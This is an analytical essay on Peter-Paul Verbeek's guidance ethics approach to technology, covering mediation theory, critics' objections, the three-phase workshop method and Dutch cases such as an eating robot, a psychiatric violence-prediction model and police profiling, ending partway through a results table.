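# Guidance ethics (begeleidingsethiek): guiding technology from within instead of judging it from outside

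## The argument for guiding technology instead of judging it

Guidance ethics (in Dutch, *begeleidingsethiek*) is an approach to the ethics of technology that the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed. Its central claim is that ethics should guide how people design a technology, embed it in society and use it. Verbeek contrasted it with assessment ethics, in which someone applies a normative theory or framework to a technology to decide whether it is acceptable. FutureLearn's *The Guidance Ethics Approach*, a text from an online course, gives medicine as the familiar example of assessment, where a medical-ethical committee reads a proposal for research or treatment and approves or rejects it.

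Peter-Paul Verbeek developed the idea of guidance ethics as a professor at the University of Twente. ECP (Platform voor de InformatieSamenleving), a Dutch public-private platform for digital questions, approached him to make his philosophy usable in practice. It formed a working group with members from companies such as KPN, IBM, Facebook and Microsoft, from three ministries, the police, care institutions and four universities. *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (2019), by Verbeek and ECP's Daniël Tijink, sets out the result, which combines a philosophical argument with a three-phase workshop method, the guidance ethics approach. An English translation followed in 2020.

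### Technological mediation

The argument starts from the idea that technologies help shape how people perceive, act and judge, so nobody can treat humans and technology as separate parties. This is the thesis of technological mediation, which Verbeek built on postphenomenology, a school founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde. Phenomenology describes how the world appears to people in experience. Ihde asked what a particular device, such as glasses or a thermometer, does to that experience. Earlier philosophers, including Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, had written about technology as one large force that alienates people from themselves and from the world.

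In *Techniek en de grens van de mens*, Verbeek explains mediation by contrasting it with two older views that he rejects. The instrumental view treats technology as a neutral means to ends that people set. Verbeek thinks this understates technology's influence, which has plainly changed the culture of the past century. The determinist view holds that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along with it. He thinks this gives technology too much power, as the history of the car shows. The car was first used for sport, and it became long-distance transport only when people came to see it that way and built the infrastructure. It then allowed them to live far from their work, which made home and work separate social worlds.

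Ihde sorted the relations between people and devices by how closely the two merge. A driver attends to the road through the car and hardly notices the car itself (an embodiment relation). A thermometer shows a number that the reader has to interpret as warm or cold (a hermeneutic relation). Someone who buys coffee from a machine interacts with the machine itself (an alterity relation), while heating and lighting stay in the background and affect how people experience everything else. Verbeek added the notion of a script, which comes from the French philosopher and anthropologist Bruno Latour. A device, like a play, can contain instructions for conduct. The standard example is the speed bump, which makes drivers slow down whatever they think about road safety.

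Ultrasound, Verbeek's most frequent example, shows the same influence on perception. A scan presents an unborn child in terms of health and disease, and it turns the parents into people who may have to decide about the child's life.

Technology can also change the moral concepts that people bring to it. Verbeek and Tijink give the example of privacy, whose meaning develops along with the technologies that move the line between private and public. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) examined how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a display. Slides on guidance ethics for a conference of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, therefore distinguish between the moral quality of a technology's effects, its influence on moral decisions, and its influence on moral frameworks. The slides link impact assessment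 only to the quality of the effects.

### From mediation to guidance

Verbeek's route from this thesis to a new task for ethics has four steps:

1. Technology and society shape each other.
2. The moral standards by which people judge technology change along with it.
3. So nobody can judge technology from a standpoint fully outside it.
4. So ethics should guide technology from within, as a participant in its design, introduction and use.

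Verbeek and Tijink cite fifty years of science and technology studies as evidence that technology and society shape each other. They also cite the printing press, which made texts easier to copy but also contributed to the Reformation and the rise of modern science. The changing meaning of privacy supports the second step of their argument.

Verbeek (2013) makes the fullest case for guiding technology instead of judging it in *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics*. He describes the traditional ethicist as a "border guard" who protects humanity against threatening technologies. If there is no border between humans and technology, the guard has nothing to defend. Verbeek compares technology with gravity and language, which it makes little sense to oppose because human existence depends on them.

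Verbeek then asks how anyone could criticise technology if there is no outside to criticise it from. He takes his answer from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated critique as a "limit attitude", a habit of looking for what is contingent in things that seem necessary. Such a critic stays within the situation but goes to its edge, and asks where a technology's influence comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. Verbeek borrowed the word "accompaniment" for the resulting ethics from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. Verbeek gives up the ambition to control technology and aims, more modestly, to take part knowingly in its development.

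A telecare system for people with the lung disease COPD illustrates the difference between judging and guiding technology. Sensors monitor a patient's activity and physical condition, and a web portal gives advice on exercise. In Verbeek's account, an assessor would ask whether the system is safe and whether its intrusion stays within acceptable norms. Verbeek also asks how constant monitoring changes patients' understanding of themselves, and who is to blame when a patient who now manages the disease makes a mistake. In response to these questions, designers could prevent patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, and a protocol could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

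The FutureLearn course text describes guidance ethics through three contrasts. The approach works "from within" rather than "from outside", staying close to a technology as it moves through society instead of assessing it from a distance. It is "bottom-up" rather than "top-down" because professionals and citizens voice the concerns they meet in daily dealings with the technology, instead of experts applying existing theories to it. It is "positive" rather than "negative" because it looks for the conditions for what people want, not the boundaries of what they do not want. It can still lead to an unfavourable view of a technology.

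Mediation theory directly supports only the preference for working from within. The bottom-up element is separate, since a committee that gave patients half its seats would work bottom-up even if it only approved or rejected technologies. Someone who disagrees with Verbeek about mediation could still favour the bottom-up and positive elements on democratic or practical grounds.

### The eating robot

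The clearest example of the shift from judging technology to guiding it comes from Siza, a Dutch organisation that cares for people with disabilities. At Het Dorp, one of its locations, people with physical disabilities and acquired brain injuries live in their own homes, and some of them cannot eat without help. An eating robot, or a robot arm on the wheelchair, brings food and drink to the resident's mouth. A care worker sets out the meal and clears up afterwards. The resident can eat in private at their own pace, or choose to have a care worker help instead.

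Verbeek and Tijink ask whether there is a way to develop and use care robots that starts from the values central to care. Someone assessing the technology would ask instead whether we may delegate the care of vulnerable people to machines. Verbeek and Tijink accept that the answer to their own question may be no, but they do not start from that answer. Their question leads to concrete conditions for using the robots. The robot's arm should be easy to wash, because residents use it to scratch their heads as well as to eat. Perhaps the robot could hold back the food while the resident is talking. Someone must be responsible if the robot injures a resident, and there must be clear rules on who pays. Care workers need training because the robot changes their role.

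Verbeek and Tijink also use the case to argue for looking at benefits. People who talk only about the human contact a robot cannot give will miss that a resident gains some dignity by being able to eat without help again.

Asking how to use the technology still involves the older question of whether we may delegate care, which depends on whether residents have a claim to something no machine can provide. If they have a claim to company at meals, everything else depends on keeping the option of a human helper, and somebody has to insist on it when the institution is short of staff. An assessor could reach the same conclusion by approving the technology on that condition. Asking "how?" brings out more detail, since a committee that debated only the delegation of care would have had little reason to find out about the head-scratching.

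### Objections to mediation theory

Verbeek set out the moral side of mediation in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011). Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduced a 2012 symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, with three critics and a reply from Verbeek.

The sharpest of them, Martin Peterson, attacked the claim that artefacts share in intentionality. Intentionality can mean the ability to form intentions or, in phenomenology, a person's directedness towards the world. Verbeek had argued that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners share in the second kind because they help to shape experience. Peterson replied that the Matterhorn also shapes experience, since climbers have experiences on it that they could not have elsewhere, yet nobody credits the mountain with a morally relevant form of intentionality.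 He also objected to Verbeek's account of a shooting, which places agency in the combination of gun and shooter while leaving human responsibility intact, because it seemed to him to give one act two agents. He called it Newspeak when Verbeek redefined freedom as the ability to relate to what determines a person.

Verbeek replied that he had never credited things with moral intentions. His claim was that technologies help to shape people's moral intentions by mediating how people relate to reality. A person can admit that a technology influenced a decision and still take responsibility for it. He added that his notion of freedom has precedents in Isaiah Berlin and Foucault. He also took Peterson to hold that artefacts matter morally only because of the human intentions behind them, and he pointed to ultrasound, which nobody developed in order to change abortion practices. This reply partly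 misses Peterson's point, because Peterson had mentioned the human origin of artefacts only as a possible way to tell them from mountains. Verbeek's better answer is that people can redesign an ultrasound scanner once they see what it does. This distinguishes the scanner from a mountain, which people cannot redesign.

Ibo van de Poel accepted that mediation is important and largely agreed with Verbeek's practical advice, but he doubted that any of it required a new concept of moral agency. If a person and a device together have agency, it does not follow that the device has some, just as a person can think but their leg cannot. He also thought the debate wrongly assumed that things must either be moral agents or have no moral importance. Laws and social structures shape conduct, and people can evaluate them morally, but no one calls them agents. Verbeek answered that things can have a share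 in moral agency without being moral agents. This seems to add little to van de Poel's simpler claim that things matter morally.

The four steps of guidance ethics require only that technologies influence conduct and standards, which van de Poel accepts, so the approach does not depend on whether technologies have agency.

Objections about prediction apply more directly to guidance ethics, because anyone who wants to guide a technology has to foresee some of its effects. Ihde, whose work Verbeek had built on, warned that people use the same device differently in different settings, and not always as its designers intended. Verbeek agreed entirely, but held that designers can make an educated guess about how a technology will be used and therefore have a duty to make one. His own work includes an example of the difficulty. Speed bumps attract skateboarders, whose presence does not necessarily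 make the road safer.

Van Driessche (2012), in *Handelings(on)bekwame technologie*, a review in the Dutch philosophy journal *Krisis*, took the point further using Latour's distinction between intermediaries and mediators. An intermediary passes on its input, so its output is predictable, while a mediator transforms its input. Van Driessche argued that Verbeek's procedure for anticipating and designing effects aims at reliable products, and therefore at intermediaries, although the theory was supposed to be about mediators. Unruly technologies end up in a category that Verbeek calls "beyond mediation".

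Van Driessche's example is a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors treated him with electrodes in the brain. The stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic, without insight into his condition. The doctors varied its frequency, strength and pulse width but found almost no middle ground between moving reasonably well while manic and being mentally normal but bedridden. In such a case, asking "how?" soon stops helping, because no setting gives a good result and someone must choose between two bad ones. The objection does not refute guidance ethics as a whole, since unpredictable effects are at least as much of a problem for an assessor who gives a single verdict in advance, and Verbeek and Tijink expect improvement to come in small, continuing steps. But it suggests that the approach works better for technologies like the eating robot, which people can adjust bit by bit, than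 for those that alter the person who has to adjust them.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if mediation theory is true, people may still be able to judge the things that shape them. Van de Poel's comparison with laws suggests that they can, since people criticise and repeal the laws that shape them. Verbeek's own comparison with language also supports this. Nobody can be against language, but a speaker can use words to reject a particular insult. What holds for technology in general also need not hold for a single device. Hardly anyone has grown up with an eating robot, for example, though everyone has grown up with cutlery of some kind. Verbeek and Tijink insist on discussing concrete applications and never technology at large, so the comparison with gravity gives them little support in the cases they discuss.

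In his more careful statements, Verbeek accepts most of this. He writes that people who give up an external position can still keep some critical distance, but should not overestimate how much. He keeps assessment as one part of accompaniment, with separate attention to what designers intend, what effects they overlook, how forcefully the technology acts on people and what results from it. In the introduction to a later book, *De techniek staat voor iets*, Tijink and Verbeek go further, arguing that people cannot judge technology from a distance because they are always working or wrestling with it, and that the idea of controlling it is an illusion. Yet they also recall that the public ignored Second Life, a much-promoted virtual world, and that the electric car went unused for decades after its invention, so people evidently do reject technologies. The defensible version of the third step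 is therefore that no judge is fully neutral, so people should be modest in their judgments but can still make them.

The claim about shifting standards raises a harder problem. Verbeek and Tijink want technology and its use to meet human values ever better, which requires a standard for what counts as better. Suppose camera glasses become common and people come to expect less privacy in the street. Little is wrong by the new standard, but people have lost something by the old one. If we judge by the new standard, any technology that spreads widely enough will become acceptable by changing what people expect. If we judge by the old one, at least some standards must stay fixed as technology changes.

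In *Postphenomenology and Ethics*, Verbeek (2023) says that guidance ethics takes its normative content from the people who follow it. This explains whose values count, but not whether a technology has already changed those values in its favour. A more promising answer is that values do not all shift at once. People who have grown used to cameras can still ask what constant observation does to autonomy, and so use one value to check a change in another. Verbeek and Tijink come close to this argument when they warn against reasoning from a single value, and when they call in their later book for sufficient protection of "core values", which only makes sense if some values last. The evidence on privacy is also compatible with this, because the Google Glass study concerned new meanings of privacy, and people can revise what a value means without ceasing to care about it.

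Mediation theory describes what speed bumps and scans do to people, but a conclusion about what ethics should do needs a further premise. Verbeek's moral premise is that designers influence people's lives whether they mean to or not, so it would be wrong for them to refuse responsibility for that influence. His practical premise, which he states cautiously, is that setting humanity against technology may not be the most productive way to change a bad arrangement. The moral premise is convincing, but it doesn't favour guiding technology over judging it, because a regulator who bans a harmful product also takes responsibility for its effects. The argument for guidance therefore depends mostly on the practical premise, which only results can support.

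A critic could accept all of mediation theory and still draw the opposite lesson. If using a technology changes the standards by which people judge it, they should judge it strictly before it arrives, while they still hold the old standards. But early verdicts face the Collingridge dilemma, which Kudina and Verbeek take up in their study. While a technology is easy to change, people do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it has become difficult to change. Kudina and Verbeek propose a modest form of anticipation based on how people talk about a new device. That is a good reason to keep watching and adjusting after a technology arrives, but not to delay rejecting one when people can already foresee grave harm.

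## How a guidance ethics workshop works

Verbeek and Tijink based a three-phase workshop on the argument for guiding technology. Participants first learn about one technology in one setting. They then discuss whom it affects, what effects it may have and which values are at stake. Finally, they propose concrete measures, which Verbeek and Tijink call action options (*handelingsopties*).

Verbeek and Tijink's 2019 booklet left much of the running of the workshop to the organiser. Tijink later wrote two manuals that turn the booklet's suggestions into a script for a workshop of about four hours. The first, *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek voor AI in de zorg*, draws on three pilots in Dutch care institutions in 2020. The second, *Handleiding*, adapted the script for other sectors in 2022.

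A case from the booklet shows how the steps work. UMC Utrecht, a university hospital, was studying a system that uses clinical notes to estimate the chance that a psychiatric patient will become aggressive within, for example, thirty days. Staff there report hundreds of incidents a year. With a good estimate, they could choose measures with the patient and perhaps the family, such as medication, more exercise or a relative staying overnight. The hospital had tested the system but was not yet using it when participants discussed it at a workshop run by ECP and Nictiz, a Dutch centre of expertise on digital health care.

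### Preparation and participants

Preparation takes about six weeks and begins with a conversation between the moderator and the initiator, the person in the organisation who wants the workshop. They agree on the case and check that the method suits the organisation's question. They also find a sponsor, often a director or board member, who opens and closes the session and has to make sure the organisation acts on the results. An expert who knows both the technology and its setting will explain the case.

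According to ECP's 2020 flyer *Begeleidingsethiek*, two trained facilitators lead the session, and a third joins them for the small-group work. Their training consists of two theoretical parts and two practice sessions under experienced supervision.

Verbeek and Tijink recommend between 10 and 30 participants, with at most 15 in one group so that people can hold a dialogue. They want as many affected parties as possible to take part, preferably people with the power to act. Tijink sorts them into professionals, citizens or patients, managers and policymakers, and IT specialists. For the Utrecht system, this could mean psychiatrists and nurses, patients and relatives, hospital managers, and the data scientists who built the model. People who never use a technology should also take part if it affects them, and a body such as a client council can speak for those who cannot come.

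Inviting outsiders can make a group feel unsafe. Tijink's solution is to hold several workshops with different participants, although he considers it essential for people from different backgrounds to meet. The moderator has to make sure that patients and others unused to such meetings get to speak in time. Under the Chatham House Rule, everyone may talk about the session afterwards but may not name who was there.

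### Phase one: one technology in one setting

The expert has 25 minutes to explain the current situation, the problem the organisation wants to solve, and how the technology would solve it. Participants may ask questions but not yet debate, and the expert should give no opinion. Verbeek and Tijink say this phase is needed because people often argue about their image of a technology instead of how it works. They therefore ask for a description that an interested outsider can follow, at a useful level of detail. For example, a group should discuss robots that help care home residents eat, not robotics in general or one individual robot.

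The rest of the workshop depends on this description, and the Utrecht case shows how easily it can mislead. Verbeek and Tijink wrote that the system predicted aggression slightly better than the questionnaires in use and considerably better than the staff's judgement. They added that a validation at a large mental health institution had given comparably good results.

*Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) reports more mixed results for the system. The study used notes from 3,189 admissions in Utrecht and measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random admission with violence than to a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Utrecht model scored 0.797, and a new model trained the same way at an institution in the Rotterdam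 area scored 0.764. But when the researchers applied the Utrecht model to the Rotterdam patients, it scored only 0.643. Another hospital could therefore copy the method but could not simply install the Utrecht model.

The model also made many errors in Utrecht itself. Of the 285 admissions it classed as high risk, 97 led to violence or threats within the first four weeks. Another 193 admissions that it had not classed as high risk also led to violence or threats in that period.

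The evidence that the system outperforms staff is indirect. *Kennisontwikkeling in de klinische psychiatrie* (Menger, Spruit and Scheepers, 2021) compares its result with AUCs of 0.70 for clinical judgement and 0.72 for structured questionnaires, both taken from other studies. *Machine Learning for Violence Risk Assessment Using Dutch Clinical Notes* (Mosteiro Romero, Rijcken and colleagues, 2021) reports that its best models did about as well as the questionnaire in use.

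Participants who knew these figures would have good reason to distrust a low estimate as well as a high one. The expert usually comes from the project under discussion, and Tijink's script doesn't have a second specialist check the expert's account, so the participants' own questions are the only safeguard.

### Phase two: actors, effects and values

The second phase starts with a brainstorm of about fifteen minutes on the actors, meaning everyone the technology involves or affects. The list is nearly always longer than any participant expected, and participants can see from it who is missing from the room. For the Utrecht system, it should include fellow patients, who can also become victims of aggression. The moderator then asks participants to occasionally consider the case from the perspective of someone absent.

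Next, participants spend half an hour on effects. Tijink recommends brainwriting, in which everyone writes down possible effects in silence for five minutes. Each person then names the one they find most relevant, and participants add the rest in an open round. The group looks for good and bad effects, in the short and long term, on individuals, organisations and society. Verbeek and Tijink ask them not to judge at first whether an effect is likely or desirable. The silence and the fixed round stop confident speakers from taking over, but in a group of fifteen, each person has less than two minutes to speak.

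The group turns to values only after discussing effects, and spends 20 to 30 minutes on them. While participants were naming effects, the co-moderator wrote down the values that seemed to lie behind them. If a participant says that "they" will know everything about her, for instance, the co-moderator notes privacy. The group checks the list, adds to it and merges overlapping items. Participants then choose the three most relevant values by putting stickers on the sheet or talking it over.

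Tijink puts effects before values because effects are more concrete, whereas many other methods begin with values or dilemmas. Almost everyone has a clear idea of effects from their own work and outlook, which is a good reason to have a mixed group. A nurse or patient may have little to say about autonomy in the abstract but can describe what happens on a ward when a doctor trusts a computer too much. Discussing effects first also makes it harder for a group to agree on a fine-sounding word that each member understands differently.

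The manuals are stricter about this order than the 2019 booklet, in which Verbeek and Tijink still allowed organisers to hand out lists of values and possible effects beforehand. In the manuals, Tijink withholds an organisation's own core values until the group has named its values, so as not to influence the group. He also became more careful about the choice of three main values. In the care manual he wrote that groups usually agree on them fairly quickly. In the general manual he dropped this remark and added that the values left out still matter.

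One fear at Utrecht was that psychiatrists would come to trust the system blindly. Verbeek and Tijink do not name the value behind this fear, but quality of care is a likely one, because a psychiatrist who doesn't question the system won't catch its mistakes. They also mention that someone might feel controlled by the system, where the value at stake could be autonomy or privacy.

### Phase three: action options

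For the last phase, the participants split into three groups of about five. One group looks for changes to the technology, another for changes to its environment, and the third for changes in people's behaviour. Each group has 30 to 40 minutes to find two or three options for each of the three chosen values.

Verbeek and Tijink use the car to explain the division. Designers can change the car itself, and ECP gives the airbag as an example. The environment includes pavements and traffic lights, social agreements about who goes where, and traffic law. Drivers take lessons and learn not to drink before driving. This last category is called "use" in the booklet, but Tijink renamed it "human" in the manuals, where it also covers people who encounter a technology without using it.

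The Utrecht case produced options of all three kinds:

- **Technology.** The psychiatrist sees the system's estimate only after entering their own analysis. This responds directly to the fear of blind trust. Designers could also make it clearer what the system bases its estimate on.
- **Environment.** A "red button" lets a patient or someone close to them have the estimate set aside if they think it is really wrong, and staff then return to the old way of working. The hospital could also agree that there must always be two judgements, one from the professional and one from the system. Staff could settle with patients and families when to use the system at all.
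- **Use.** Staff receive training so that they can explain what they are doing and why, as they would with an MRI scan. Patients should know that the hospital uses AI and that they can ask for a second opinion.

These options are far more specific than a general principle of human oversight, and a hospital could start on several of them at once. But a psychiatrist who has to judge first can still drop that judgement on seeing the number, and the rule of two judgements does not settle which one counts when they differ. The red button is useful because about two thirds of the admissions the model classed as high risk in the study had no recorded incident in the period it covered. Pressing it, though, only brings back the staff's own assessment, which may be just as unfavourable to the patient.

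Verbeek and Tijink warn that people easily propose measures for someone else to carry out. They advise moderators to look for options that someone at the table can take on, and to keep asking questions when a proposal is vague. The groups then present their results to each other in about twenty minutes. After the expert and the participants respond, the sponsor explains what the organisation will do next.

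### Reporting and follow-up

The co-moderator drafts a report, and participants have at most a week to comment. The report is normally public, but participants can ask to keep their names out of it, and an organisation can ask for confidentiality. Moderators also advise the organisation to write a working document that turns the options into tasks. Tijink added an appendix on this document to the general manual. The organisation ranks the options by relevance and feasibility, names someone to carry out each one, and submits the plan to its management team or another decision-making body. It can use a spreadsheet to record which options it has carried out.

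The public report is less useful for judging how well a session went. ECP's template for these reports, *Verslag workshop Aanpak Begeleidingsethiek*, already includes a closing paragraph stating that participants gained many new insights and that the session was a success. Moderators can change this text, but a favourable ending is weak evidence of what participants thought.

### Comparison with other methods

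Three other methods partly overlap with the workshop. Value sensitive design, which the American computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, brings values into the design process through conceptual, empirical and technical research. In moral case deliberation (*moreel beraad*), which is common in Dutch care, colleagues examine a moral dilemma together. The Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms (IAMA) is a questionnaire that Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021.

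| Method | What it starts from | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance ethics approach | One technology in one setting, and the effects that participants expect | Action options for technology, environment and users |
| Value sensitive design | A technology in development, and research into the values of users and others affected | Design requirements and a design that meets them |
| Moral case deliberation | A moral dilemma of any kind, and arguments for and against | A considered judgement |
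| IAMA | A planned algorithm, and set questions on its purpose, data, use and effect on human rights | Written answers that support a decision on whether and how to use it |

At Utrecht, designers using value sensitive design could test several ways of showing the estimate to psychiatrists, but this would take much longer than an afternoon. Moral case deliberation would suit questions such as whether staff may act on an estimate that the patient disputes. A team working through the IAMA would have to consider discrimination and proportionality even if nobody had thought of them. The guidance ethics approach is quicker than a full design process and covers rules and training as well as design, but it has no fixed list of issues that a group must discuss.

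### Limits of the procedure

The workshop has no fixed list of values, so the values come from what the participants mention. Verbeek accepts this in principle in *Postphenomenology and Ethics*, but in practice it gives a lot of influence to whoever invites the participants, since the group cannot correct for people who are not there. Some influence also goes to the co-moderator, who decides whether a remark about being watched counts as privacy or autonomy, though the group can correct those decisions.

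The published options for Utrecht illustrate the risk. None of them addresses whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of patients than others. The question is serious because the model learns from what staff write about patients, and because Menger and colleagues could not have compared error rates by ethnic background, for example. Their demographic data covered only sex, year of birth and diagnosis. The booklet gives only examples of options, so someone may have raised the point at the workshop. Participants in the care pilots did call for attention to bias, but nothing in the script ensures that a workshop will discuss it.

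Starting from effects also puts objections of principle at a disadvantage. Staff wrote the Utrecht notes to treat patients, and the hospital's ethics committee decided that the researchers did not need consent to reuse them with identifying details removed. A patient might think it wrong to use such notes to estimate how dangerous someone is, whatever the consequences. In the workshop, that patient would be asked for an effect and would probably have to say something like "patients will confide less in their nurses". That is a different objection, and better evidence could refute it without refuting the first.

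Choosing three values does not settle conflicts between them. Suppose a group chooses safety, autonomy and quality of care. The red button strengthens the patient's autonomy, but a nurse could see it as a threat to safety, because patients the model classed as high risk were about five times as likely as the others to become violent. The script has a step for working out how an option can strengthen one value, but none for working out how it might weaken another. The small groups work separately, and there is time for only a few questions when they report back.

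Verbeek and Tijink do not expect participants to agree on how much each value matters. They hope that people will understand why others care about a value, and a good conversation between a patient and a nurse may well achieve that. In Tijink's procedure, management decides whether the ward gets a red button weeks later, when it ranks the options by relevance and feasibility. He advises organisations to involve the participants in this decision, but they have no vote.

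## Use in Dutch government and care, and what the workshops produced

Dozens of Dutch public bodies and care organisations have held guidance ethics workshops. Tijink counted more than 80 cases in a 2023 set of slides, *Waardengedreven Dialogen Digitalisering*. His later book with Verbeek mentions almost a hundred sessions, and in October 2024 he told the Dutch association of information professionals that the figure was more than 100.

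He named just under fifty of these, with 27 in care, 13 in public administration, and the rest in policing, energy and insurance. The infrastructure ministry used the approach for motorway cameras, the education ministry for cloud services in schools, and the health ministry for CoronaMelder, the government's contact-tracing app. Sessions for the interior ministry covered social media monitoring, online age checks and generative AI. The province of Overijssel discussed satellite observation of industrial estates, and Amsterdam discussed cars that scan the streets for stolen vehicles. VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, had already been part of ECP's working group, and Tijink's list includes it, with sessions in places such as Den Bosch and Veldhoven.

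These figures count workshops and do not measure how many organisations use the approach routinely. Use is also uneven, since nine of the 13 hospital cases come from Leiden University Medical Center (LUMC). Tijink presented routine use as a further step, for which an organisation would train an ethics team of 10 to 15 people and two or three moderators of its own. The count may also be too low, because ECP wanted from the start to enable outsiders to run sessions (ECP, 2022) and may not hear about all of them.

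In 2020 the health ministry asked ECP to validate the approach for AI in care, and ECP ran pilots at LUMC, at the mental health institute Trimbos and at Siza, the organisation with the eating robot. ECP (2022) concluded that the approach had worked excellently in all three. But ECP was judging its own method, so detailed session reports and published studies are better evidence.

### The organised-crime data project

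*Zicht op Ondermijning* ("a view of undermining") is a government project that combines data to find out where organised crime takes hold. "Undermining" is the Dutch term for crime that damages public institutions and people's trust in them, often by misusing legitimate businesses or foundations. The founding agreement, published in the Staatscourant (the government gazette) as *City Deal zicht op ondermijning* (2017), lists the municipalities of Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam, Utrecht and Tilburg among the parties, along with three ministries, the police and the national statistics office, CBS.

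Analysts use sources such as CBS data and the land registry. For example, they look for "wind catchers" (*windvangers*), people who own property despite having no income or wealth and may be holding it for someone else. The results show how common wind catchers are in each neighbourhood, but don't identify them.

An official from the interior ministry brought the project to ECP's working group, and it became one of the four cases in the 2019 booklet. The interior ministry, the justice ministry and the police were all parties to the project and members of the working group. No organisation in the group represented residents of the neighbourhoods under study.

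Verbeek and Tijink list nine action options for the project, but they describe eight of them as choices already made or rules already in force. The project shows results by neighbourhood to protect privacy, and it avoids "black box" models even though this limits the AI it can use. A second person checks every analysis for bias, and CBS checks that nobody can trace the output to an individual. Only a few people have access to the detailed data, and the system logs what analysts do. Analysts must sign a confidentiality agreement and must not have worked in criminal investigation in the previous two years. The remaining option, training policy staff in the value and limits of data analysis, reads like a new task.

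These are serious safeguards, and setting them out by technology, environment and use may have been useful, but they are weak evidence that the approach generates new measures. Showing results by neighbourhood protects individuals, but it could damage a whole neighbourhood's reputation. Verbeek and Tijink write that conversations with residents help to give the patterns meaning, yet none of the nine options includes any.

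The project has since grown. *Zicht op Ondermijning*, a 2026 presentation by Koerntjes, van der Heijden and Nipius, describes it as a permanent interior ministry programme with 22 municipalities actively involved, aimed at prevention, not detection. This growth is weak evidence about guidance ethics, because most of the safeguards did not come from the discussion. The booklet's list of options names nobody to organise the training and records no follow-up.

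### Profiling in Roermond

In 2019, the police asked ECP to try the approach on police work. The police liked the idea of an ethics that did more than put up obstacles. Two officials responsible for police data had written that it would be unethical for the police to fail to act when they could.

ECP's *Begeleidingsethiek bij de politie* (2020) describes two half-day sessions in November 2019. About 15 people attended each, including five who prepared and ran them. Almost all the participants came from the police, including operational staff, people from the police academy and the data protection officer.

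The first session dealt with a designer outlet centre in Roermond, near the German border, where organised groups were shoplifting and picking pockets. Earlier research had found that gangs from Eastern Europe, often staying in Germany, came by car, so the police and their partners were setting up a network of cameras and other sensors on the roads into and out of the town. Cameras would read the country code on a number plate, and a millimetre-wave detector would count the people in the car by their heartbeats. These details and the car's route formed part of a profile that officers used to identify cars that deserved extra attention.

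Participants named five positive effects and 17 negative ones. They expected less shoplifting, but also feared bias, false alarms, and use of the data for other purposes. They listed both more and less trust in the police as possible effects. The group then chose five main values: safety, equality, efficiency, privacy and openness.

Their options included stricter demands on suppliers, a record of how each profile came about, training for the officers who use the system, and a committee to review profiles in use. The group also proposed a "stop trigger", a condition agreed in advance for ending the use of the technology. Its only example was a fall in crime, so the police would stop once the system had succeeded, but not if it kept singling out innocent drivers. The group also wanted to ask shoppers, suppliers and local politicians whether the problem was a matter for the police at all, and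 whether sensors were the right answer. The workshop therefore allowed doubts about the whole project, but left them for a later conversation.

The options for equality were weaker. One group wanted to keep only the parts of the profile that the police could justify statistically. This would limit the amount of data, but a country code can improve a prediction and still expose every driver from that country to more checks. None of the options addressed whether the police should use the country code at all. The group could have given that question to the review committee but did not.

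### Facial recognition at the Amsterdam Arena

The next day's session was about facial recognition at the Johan Cruijff Arena, a football stadium in Amsterdam. The police, the city, the stadium and the research organisation TNO were working on a system to identify people involved in vandalism or abusive chanting. It would photograph each visitor and convert the proportions of the face into numbers, from which nobody was supposed to be able to reconstruct the face. It would encrypt the numbers, link them to the visitor's ticket, and delete the photo after the game. Staff could then compare a camera image from an incident with the stored numbers. The comparison would give only a probability that they belonged to the same person, because two people can have almost the same proportions.

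The participants chose transparency, proportionality, trust and safety as their main values. Privacy was on the longer list but was not selected, even though the system would process every visitor's face. The group still proposed privacy measures, such as an independent keyholder for the encryption and fixed limits on storage. It also wanted investment to make the system equally accurate for people of all races. The stadium could restrict facial recognition to certain matches and sections of the stands, and it should make clear whether it was acting commercially or helping to enforce the law.

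Some of these options would make a difference to visitors, especially the restriction to certain matches. But participants had noted that people who refused a photo could not enter the stadium, and no option gave them another way in. The group recommended telling fans and neighbours that the new method was an improvement because it was privacy-friendly. Fans might have disagreed, but they did not take part in the workshop. Neither did Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, although the group had listed it as an actor.

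Participants noticed this problem themselves, saying in their feedback after the two sessions that the perspective had remained mainly internal and that outsiders could bring fresh views and wider support. They also wanted more facts about the cases and the law. They valued being able to exchange information without having to win an argument, and several said they had gained new insights.

ECP lists the next steps only as ideas to explore. The police could train their own moderators, use the approach in leadership courses, or choose some of the options and decide who has the authority to approve them. The report does not record that the police or the stadium adopted any option.

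### Three workshops in disability care

For *Action Opportunities to Pursue Responsible Digital Care for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (2024), Siebelink, van Dam and colleagues observed three care workshops in 2022, each three and a half hours long. The first was about a web application that helps staff cook for groups of residents. The second was about an app in which people record how tense they feel and choose something to calm them down, such as music. The third was about SARA, a social robot that offers games and exercises to older people during day care.

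Participants wrote down effects, values and options in a questionnaire during the session, and the researchers checked the answers against photographs of the flip charts. Two researchers then independently sorted the effects into themes and discussed their differences until they agreed.

| Technology | Participants | People with intellectual disabilities or their representatives | Effects | Values | Action options |
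|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking application | 10 | 2 | 102 | 13 | 74 |
| Stress app | 10 | 0 | 66 | 7 | 54 |
| Social robot | 6 | 0 | 64 | 13 | 28 |
| Total | 26 | 2 | 232 | 33 | 156 |

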